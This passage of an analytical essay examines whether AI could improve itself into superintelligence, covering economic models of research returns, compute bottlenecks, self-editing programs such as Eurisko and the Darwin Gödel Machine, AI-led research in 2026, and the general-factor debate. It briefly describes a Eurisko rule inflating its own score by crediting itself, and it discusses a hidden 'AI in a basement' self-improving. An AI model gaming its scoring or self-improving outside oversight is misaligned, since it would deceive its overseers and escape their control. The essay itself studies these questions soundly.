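This doesn't fully explain ARC-AGI-3, because threefold a month is very fast. Developers may have worked especially hard on the skills it requires. The software around a model also makes a large difference. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, the foundation also tested the same weights with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game, and the score was 99.9 percent. Apparently, one missing piece outside the network was holding back much of what the model could do, as one would expect from the threshold argument, though the model was already very capable without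 it.

A steady index is also weaker evidence against jumps than it appears, because an average can hide a sudden change in one ability that few tests measure. The index does rule out the largest kind of jump for the period it covers. Greenblatt's jump of two years' progress would be about 30 points, and the index rose only 17 points in total from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. This is consistent with Byrnes's view, because he expects the jump to come from a method that nobody has found, and nearly all the systems behind the index are language models.

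## Whether a program can improve itself to superintelligence

People did most of the work behind the systems in Epoch's index. I. J. Good and Yudkowsky expected a much sharper rise once an AI could do that work itself. A program skilled at AI research improves its own code. The improved program is better at AI research, so it finds the next improvement sooner. (The objection from Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule this out, because a more able program need not be more complex.) But the program finds the easy improvements first, so each new one tends to be harder to find. The loop produces an explosion only if the program's skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

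### A model of the loop

Economists describe this race with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If AI programs do all the research on a fixed set of chips, the research effort grows with *A*, and a simple form of the model is

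$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k \cdot A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

- $dA/dt$ is the speed at which the software improves.
- $k$ is a constant that covers everything fixed, including the number of chips.
- $\lambda$ measures how much better software speeds up research. If doubling *A* provides twice as many AI researchers and research then goes twice as fast, λ is 1. It is lower if the extra researchers duplicate each other's work, and it could be higher if better software also makes each researcher cleverer.
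- $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At β = 0 they don't get harder at all. At β = 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage gain from the same amount of research.
- The 1 in the exponent means that *A* grows at a steady percentage rate if λ and β are equal.

The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, so researchers usually quote the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. If β is 1 and r is 1.2, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^0.2. It rises by 15 percent each time *A* doubles, so each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.8 instead, the growth rate falls as *A* grows, and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

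| r | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 years | Doublings keep getting slower |
| 1 | 10 years | One doubling a year |
| 1.2 | 5.8 years | Endlessly many doublings by 7.7 years |

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the last entry only means that growth would continue until something outside the model stopped it.

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But at r = 0.8 there wouldn't be one, even if the machine did all the research and did it well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

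Even if r is above 1, the rise may not be as sharp as the basement scenario requires. At r = 1.2, all the doublings fit into two years only if the first takes about three months. A common estimate of recent progress is that software efficiency triples every year. At that rate, the first doubling takes between seven and eight months and the whole series nearly five years. Automation would probably shorten the first doubling, but r doesn't determine by how much.

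*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of each small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The threshold need not fall at any particular level of ability, such as the human level. AI research could also cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. In the example with r = 1.2, the first three doublings take 12, 10.4 and 9.1 months, a change that would be easy to miss with measurements as rough as today's.

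### What the returns have been so far

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the uncertainty was wide enough that values below 1 were also plausible. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also thought the evidence suggested that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

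Papers are a poor measure of research effort because much of AI research consists of training models. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's records after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By their figures, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period, so r is about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

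This estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where researchers and computing power probably increased more slowly. Including that outside work would lower the growth in effort and raise r. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to lower r. The estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on the extra chips. They also measure the compute needed to train a model. The number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run each one, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar there.

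The model may also fail at these speeds. Economists have tested it on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply the number of researchers by a thousand in a year or two. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress almost immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

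They also point out that most of these models describe AIs becoming more numerous, while people who worry about an explosion usually imagine AIs becoming smarter. An infinite supply of GPT-2s would be of little use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to separate the effects of efficiency and capability. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. Research needs both kinds of task, so improving AI at the tasks it can do helps less and less while people remain slow at the rest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

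### Experiments need chips

In practice, an AI with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a network to find out whether it works. The simple model leaves this out and treats research as consisting entirely of thinking. On fixed hardware, a thousand times as many AI researchers might not speed up research at all, because they would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. They could avoid this if more thought can replace experiments, for example by identifying bad ideas before anyone tests them.

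*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the threshold changes if the number of AI researchers grows while the hardware stays the same.

| Relation between thought and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Thought can easily replace compute | r above 1 |
| Thought can partly replace compute | r times the share of thought in research above 1 |
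| Thought cannot make up for a lack of compute | β below 0, so that improvements get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers and no AI help. In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill estimate that two-thirds of the research effort comes from compute, so they divide all their values of r by three, which puts every value below 1.

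Whitfill and Wu tested which case is closest to the truth by looking at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers can replace each other, a company should buy a lot more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of compute to researchers for each 1 percent change in their relative price. An elasticity above 1 corresponds to the top row of the table, and one below 1 to the bottom row.

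Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggested that compute and thought were good substitutes. But models had also grown much larger during those years, so a test close to the size of the leading models needed far more compute. When they used the number of such tests a company could run instead of its total computing power, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero more thought can't make up for missing experiments at all.

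Both estimates rely on the same 27 data points and a good deal of guesswork. One assumption was that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, a ratio that came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute that year went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The two results show little more than that the answer depends on what counts as an experiment.

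Even if compute imposes a hard limit, software could improve sharply before progress slows. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, considers a standard formula in which thought and compute are moderately poor substitutes. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster than today. Suppose software would otherwise have tripled in a year, β is 1, and progress suddenly becomes 30 times faster. The next ninefold gain would take about three months instead of two years. But a thousandfold gain would take about 30 years, because the research effort couldn't grow any further while improvements kept getting harder to find.

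A shortage of compute could matter less than these formulas imply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that researchers could get better at predicting large runs from small ones, run experiments more efficiently, or turn to methods that need less compute. The first is harder with language models, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements help mainly in large runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern, in which a model's capability equals its training compute *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* stays at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

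Byrnes's undiscovered method would let full-size experiments run on much less computing power. By his figures, a large company could run thousands of them at once. An AI confined to the basement could complete only about 16 a year, assuming that each training run occupies ten H100s for 23 days at full speed and that the AI needs none of the chips for its own thinking.

### Programs that have rewritten themselves

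The simplest self-improving program is an optimising compiler, which Yudkowsky used as an example in 2008. A compiler translates human-written code into machine instructions, and an optimising one makes those instructions run faster. Given its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. But the new compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so compiling the source code again gives the same result a little sooner, and the improvement ends after one pass. In the model, λ is zero because the extra speed doesn't help the compiler find further improvements.

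Lenat's Eurisko went further in the early 1980s because it could change how it searched. It stored its rules of thumb in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could rewrite another rule or itself. Its best-known test was a national tournament in which players designed spaceship fleets under a very long set of rules. Eurisko won in 1981 with a fleet made up mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had checked its results every morning and thrown out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

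Eurisko's programming language and Lenat's judgement of what was interesting stayed the same throughout. One rule came to list itself as a creator of other rules' discoveries, which raised its score without making it useful. Over time, Eurisko found fewer and fewer changes worth keeping. Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown looked for the reason in Lenat's earlier program, which had invented mathematical concepts. A small random change to a short mathematical definition often gives another sensible definition, but such a change to a rule of thumb mostly gives nonsense.

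Language models can propose much better changes than Eurisko could. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI used one to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that writes software and edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change will help. The 2025 program tests each change instead. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, has it propose and write a modification to itself, and scores the result on programming problems.

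After 80 rounds, the program's score on a set of real software repairs had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a similar run on a separate test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 percent. The program had given itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best one. But it never changed the weights of the language model inside it, or the procedure for choosing which versions to keep. It ended up about as good as the best human-designed open-source programs of its kind. When the researchers put a newer language model into the finished program, the score rose to almost 60 percent without any more self-editing.

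That run is too short to show where self-editing would have levelled off. It does show that rewriting the code around a model can more than double its score, a bigger gain than many researchers would have expected. It is much less clear that the later versions were better at improving themselves, which the loop requires. The Darwin Gödel Machine used programming skill as a stand-in for that ability, but a program can get better at fixing bugs without getting better at inventing ways to fix them.

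Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, came closer to improving its own language model. People give it a program and an automatic way to score it, and Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program over many rounds. AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini itself, and Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries cut training time by 1 percent. A loop that gained 1 percent per generation would need about 70 generations to double its efficiency. AlphaEvolve made Gemini train faster but did not change what it learned, and people still chose the problems and wrote the scoring.

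Cunningham and colleagues expect more growth spurts of this kind, because AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose training takes 100 hours of one calculation and 100 hours of another. If an AI makes the first one instant, training takes half as long, and no further work on that calculation will help. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since a calculation that already uses its chips at 50 percent of their capacity can get only twice as fast. A spurt can therefore satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then end.

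All four programs left something important unchanged, which limited how far they got. A company that uses its AI to design and train the next one can in principle change everything except its staff and its chips. Such a company is a better test of the idea than any program that edits itself, though it is much less like a brain in a box.

### Hanson's argument from economic history

Hanson uses his UberTool story to ask why anyone should expect a self-improvement loop to run away when so many others haven't. Tools have always helped people make better tools, sometimes in quick succession. He opened his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky by claiming that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

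Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving those same tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference, because Engelbart already had the key ideas and was missing the thousands of small ones.

The transitions that did transform the economy gave their pioneers smaller leads than one might expect. According to Hanson, a competitor's lead grows if early wins make later wins easier or if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors can copy each other, share standards, or need each other's products. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival. The first farmers and the first industrial nations did not, which Hanson attributed mainly to information having become much harder to keep secret. He thought this was a good sign for the next transition.

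Hanson wrote in 2008 that another transition following the same pattern could leave the world economy doubling in weeks instead of years. He doubted only that this growth would be confined to one small team.

Yudkowsky agreed with the factors on Hanson's list but thought it left out the most important one, which he called recursivity. This is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said recursivity and the advantage built up from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. In his fuller reply, he argued that Engelbart's tools, like farming and the steam engine, left their users' brains unchanged. If typing, filing and searching take up a fifth of an engineer's time and a computer makes them instant, the engineer works 25 percent faster, but that fifth can't be improved any further. By contrast, an AI that redesigned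 itself would change the part that does the thinking.

This answers Engelbart's case well, but it is a weaker answer to the argument about small insights. A mind that can change its own design may still need thousands of separate changes, most of which help only a little. The Darwin Gödel Machine progressed in a similar way. Copies of an AI could serve as the missing community, with some building and others testing, and they could work much faster than Engelbart's users. But that would take a lot of hardware, so the argument is stronger for a large company than for a small team in a basement.

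People can now also test Yudkowsky's distinction. If Engelbart failed because his tools left the thinking to people, AI research should speed up as AI takes over more of the thinking.

### AI-led research in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by its own model, Claude. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in six months.

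The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published the same month, found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, the work as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster. To double the pace that way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. In practice, Claude also helps with work that people lead, but experiments still have to wait for chips.

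Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of how close this feedback is to sustaining itself. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to exceed 1:

- The returns to research, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
- The number of points that a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when software efficiency increases by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate this at 6.5.
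- The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index.

The product exceeds 1 if each point adds at least 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Opus 4.8 is also 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first tool that let Claude write software on its own. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were estimating that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have required productivity to increase more than ninefold. Cunningham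 and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

Nine percent is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a wider survey reported only 1.4- to twofold gains. A twofold gain would be 4 to 5 percent per point. Human labour is also only part of research, so doubling people's productivity would less than double the total research effort. The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain because it depends on the returns to research. If those were 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 30 percent.

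An average since early 2025 could hide a recent increase, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude models' decisions about AI research with those of its human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. But automated research may reach diminishing returns quickly, and much past progress came from better training data, which an AI can't always produce. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and a group of forecasters with strong records gave 8 percent.

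Another loop doesn't depend on clever software. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can contribute to a self-sustaining acceleration, and could produce one by itself if it were strong enough. It takes longer because it requires new factories and power stations, and it depends on adding hardware rather than making do with a modest amount.

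AI-led research is already much larger in scale than one program on one server. About 30,000 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, were running at once on Anthropic's main research platform. Hanson would recognise this as a large community of builders, even if most of its members are copies of Claude. An AI in a basement would have to improve itself faster than all of them and the people who direct them. With the same methods and ten chips, it would have almost no chance, so its owners would need to have found something the larger group had missed.

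## Whether intelligence is one ability or many

The models of self-improvement describe how fast an AI's ability rises on a single scale. Many critics say no such scale exists. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, a program could be very good at some and very bad at the rest. There might then never be one system that is superhuman at nearly all intellectual work, which the fourth part of the claim requires.

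### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Biologists gave up the ladder because every living species has had equally long to evolve. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly lists a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and several other animals, and points out that nobody has a measure that ranks them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly also argues that there are trade-offs between abilities, and expects any general-purpose mind to lose to specialised ones, just as a Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none of them very well.

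Steven Pinker accepts that intelligence tests measure something real. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*, or general intelligence. The blogger Sarah Constantin asked why that number couldn't keep rising in machines, well past the highest human scores. In his answer, published in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. The rating is informative because a car with a more powerful engine often has a better sound system too. But it doesn't explain how an engine works, and nobody could build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He adds that a few lines of code can beat anyone at repeating long strings of digits, one part of an IQ test, but that this doesn't help a machine drive a car or cure cancer.

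In his earlier exchange with Aaronson, Pinker replied similarly to the idea of an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster, writing that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind, and thinking faster would only have led him to give that advice sooner.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet went further and denied that intelligence belongs to a brain at all. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's summary, in which a brain is one piece of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Chollet imagined putting a newborn human brain into the body of an octopus, and doubted that it would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days. He also pointed out that children who grow up in the wild, away from other people, don't develop human intelligence.

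In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. To get an overall score, someone has to list the kinds of task, weight each one and add up the results. The score is precise, but an equally sensible list with different weights would produce a very different one.

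Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses are where people don't expect them. A program that recognises objects very reliably can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, a mistake no person would make. They don't count such mistakes as proof of stupidity, since people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine is good at anything else. They expect AI to surpass people at a great many things, but they expect people to keep some advantages as long as the two kinds of mind have different designs.

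### No free lunch

Chollet supported his argument with the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known of these theorems in 1997.

Predicting coin flips is a simple case. Three flips have eight possible sequences. One method predicts that the third flip will match the second, and another predicts that it will differ. After any two flips, one method is right if the third is heads and the other is right if it is tails, so each is right in exactly four of the eight sequences. Longer sequences and cleverer methods make no difference, as long as every sequence counts equally.

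Counting every sequence equally amounts to assuming that the past tells you nothing about the future. In a world like that, a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row is still just as likely to land tails next. The actual world isn't like that, so a method can do well in it by looking for patterns. In the reply to Chollet that he wrote for MIRI, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule says

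$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, this rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of one in six, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about two in three. It works without advance information about which way the coin is biased. It can't detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, but a person can. Solomonoff's predictor could find any pattern that a short program generates. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others, because they do well in a wider range of the environments that our world is likely to contain.

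This kind of generality also sacrifices little predictive accuracy. Suppose a fair coin gives exactly 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Someone who said 50–50 every time would have given that exact sequence about 25 times as much probability as the rule did. If the coin is biased and gives 730 heads, the rule would have given the sequence about 10⁴⁶ times as much probability as the 50–50 forecast.

Despite this reply, the theorem still shows that every learning method has to favour some patterns over others, and that a method whose assumptions closely suit one field can beat a broader method there if both have the same resources. But it doesn't show how large that advantage is, or that human beings are anywhere near the limit of how general a mind can be.

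Yudkowsky had other answers to the points about bodies and culture. Nothing in human evolution prepared people to work on the Moon, but they can do it and an octopus can't. The part of the brain that controls movement may well be too specialised to run eight limbs, but people could use machine-learning software to train a separate program to do it. On culture, he wrote that human civilisation "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play", since there were no aliens to teach it. He is right that culture doesn't have to come from outside, but it took many people and a very long time to develop, so Chollet's point still has some weight against a system that is supposed to learn alone and quickly.

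### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he considers the generality of human intelligence an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

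Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was also impressed that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, and he gave this more weight than how people play chess.

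Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is much weaker than his argument about human inventions. An old home computer is also an approximate Turing machine, and so is AIXItl, which is far too slow to use. Kelly had already objected in 2017 that all computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time. The inventions are better evidence because they show people doing well at things that evolution can't have specifically prepared them for.

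LeCun's chess example doesn't help him much either. It shows that machines can beat people at chess, which nobody disputes. A general mind must do many different things, but it need not be the best at any of them.

A month later, Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis had called today's AI systems "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). He and LeCun disagree about whether the goal makes sense, but neither thinks anyone has reached it.

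Two months after the dispute, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case for specialisation more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They answer Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also think competition favours specialists, in nature and in business. A system that spreads a fixed supply of energy over more tasks has less for each one, and over infinitely many tasks it has practically none. Training a network on one task can also make it worse at another. They conclude that the AI that folds proteins should be a different system from the one that folds laundry.

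The argument about infinitely many tasks is correct but has little bearing on superintelligence, which has to cover only the intellectual work that people do. That work involves a large but finite number of tasks, and many of them overlap. Someone who learns statistics, for example, can use it in both medicine and economics. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that one system could match the specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some large language models already do. To its users, it would still be a single system that does everything.

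Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They prefer not to call such a system general, but it could become superhuman at whatever its owners asked of it, so their goal is very close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

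They also leave some room for simple code. They accept that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat those that rely on expert knowledge, and they expect that building a good protein-folding program will require less and less knowledge of proteins. One short learning program could then produce many specialists. But they doubt that any single architecture will do this, and they argue that adapting quickly requires several kinds of model working together.

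### Beating people without a common scale

The many-abilities objection conflates two questions: whether a machine could be better than people at every important kind of intellectual work, and whether one simple program could make a machine that capable.

Judging an AI more capable than humans doesn't always require a single scale of intelligence. Suppose an AI does better than the best human at each of a hundred kinds of intellectual work. It then has the higher total whatever weights anybody chooses, so nobody has to decide whether chemistry counts for more than law. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem with weights appears only when the AI is ahead on some kinds of work and humans are ahead on others. If the AI were ahead on 95 of the hundred, people could still argue about how much the other five matter, but it would be odd to conclude that the AI wasn't more capable overall.

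Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares accept the objection's main premise. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* answers "No. But there are levels AI hasn't reached." They note that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans far surpass chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) similarly argues that arguments for an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do.

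Kelly's trade-offs limit what a mind can do with a given amount of hardware, but a much larger system could still beat a smaller one at everything. A machine could be much larger than a human brain, which has to be small enough to be born and run on about 20 watts. Kelly notes that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His example shows that combining many abilities in one machine can take a long time, but not that it is impossible.

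Pinker also warned against forecasts that rest on imagination and ignore costs. In the 1960s forecasters promised nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which nobody has built because they would be very difficult to make and hardly worth having. Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one invention to do such different things, and how hard each of them would be. Those doubts would have been sound as advice to engineers at the start of a century of work, but wrong as an argument that the device was impossible.

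Pinker's best example is driving. It has a simple goal and only a few controls, and he had expected machines to surpass people at it years earlier. Their limited success by 2022 had come from enormous engineering effort on that one problem, not from an AI with a high IQ. If every ability needs an effort like that, machines may eventually do everything better than people, but not because of a short program. A company could bundle a thousand such specialized systems into one product, which would count as superintelligence but would be evidence against the simple-core hypothesis.

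Simple code is enough only if the abilities rise together from a common source. The many-abilities objection is stronger here, because showing that the abilities can be combined doesn't show that one cause would produce them all. Yudkowsky's octopus example suggests that the common source might be skill at building learning programs. A mind with that skill can make a specialist program for any ability it lacks, as people have done for chess. It would still need data or practice in every new field, which can be hard to get outside board games.

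### Finding a general factor

Researchers can check whether the abilities of existing AI systems rise together. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated. He proposed that one underlying quantity contributed to all of them. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *j* is

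$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j$$

where *g* is the general factor, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and *e* is everything specific to that test. All the scores are on a scale with the same average and spread. If one test has a loading of 0.9 and another 0.8, the model predicts a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. Factor analysis works backwards from a table of correlations to the loadings that best reproduce it, and finds out whether one factor is enough or more are necessary. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test that *g* accounts for, here 81 and 64 percent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical share across a whole set of human tests.

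To apply this to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with a very large sample of language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten tests from the public leaderboard of the company Artificial Analysis. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 version of the same leaderboard, so the two 2026 results are not fully independent.

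| Study | Models | Tests | Variation in scores that the main factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four figures are higher than the usual human one. Zhu also checked whether a second factor was needed by comparing the real scores with random numbers in a table of the same size. The main factor accounted for as much variation as 9.5 average tests, while the strongest factor in random data rarely exceeded 1.8. The second factor in the real scores fell below what chance would produce, so by this standard one factor was enough.

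However, the number of factors depends a good deal on the method. Zhu mentions a study of 29 models that found three factors and another of 60 models that found eight. The second study used a more generous rule for keeping factors.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises so smoothly over time, assumes a single factor from the start. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The method gives each model one number for ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *α*. The expected score is

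$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50 percent. If *α*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it should score 88 percent. A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores. An old model can then be compared with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as the scores of other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on. The factor analyses are evidence that abilities rise together, but the existence of the index isn't, because the method would give every model a single number even if abilities were completely separate.

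Zhu ran a stricter test by predicting models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. He focused mainly on four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as completing professional assignments and handling bank customers. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81 percent, but the gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. The data may reflect several distinct abilities, but the average contains most of the useful information.

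### What the models share

A strong general factor doesn't show that the models have one general mechanism. The word processor, spreadsheet and email program in an office suite might share no code. If the company improves all three a little with every release, later versions will beat earlier ones on every test. A factor analysis of the releases would then find a very strong general factor, but only because the company improves all three programs together.

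Something similar evidently happens with AI models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When he subtracted the trend over time from every test, the factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. (He calculated these shares from the variation that the tests have in common, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.) The sample was so small that the fall could have been anywhere from nothing to 33 points. When Krakauer made a similar correction with 19 models, the share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

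Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the number of weights in a model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. When Kearns corrected his own scores for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer describes two further influences that have no real equivalent in human testing. Nearly all language models learn from overlapping collections of Internet text, so they tend to know the same things. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and try to raise scores on all of them. Either influence could make scores rise together without a shared mechanism for thinking.

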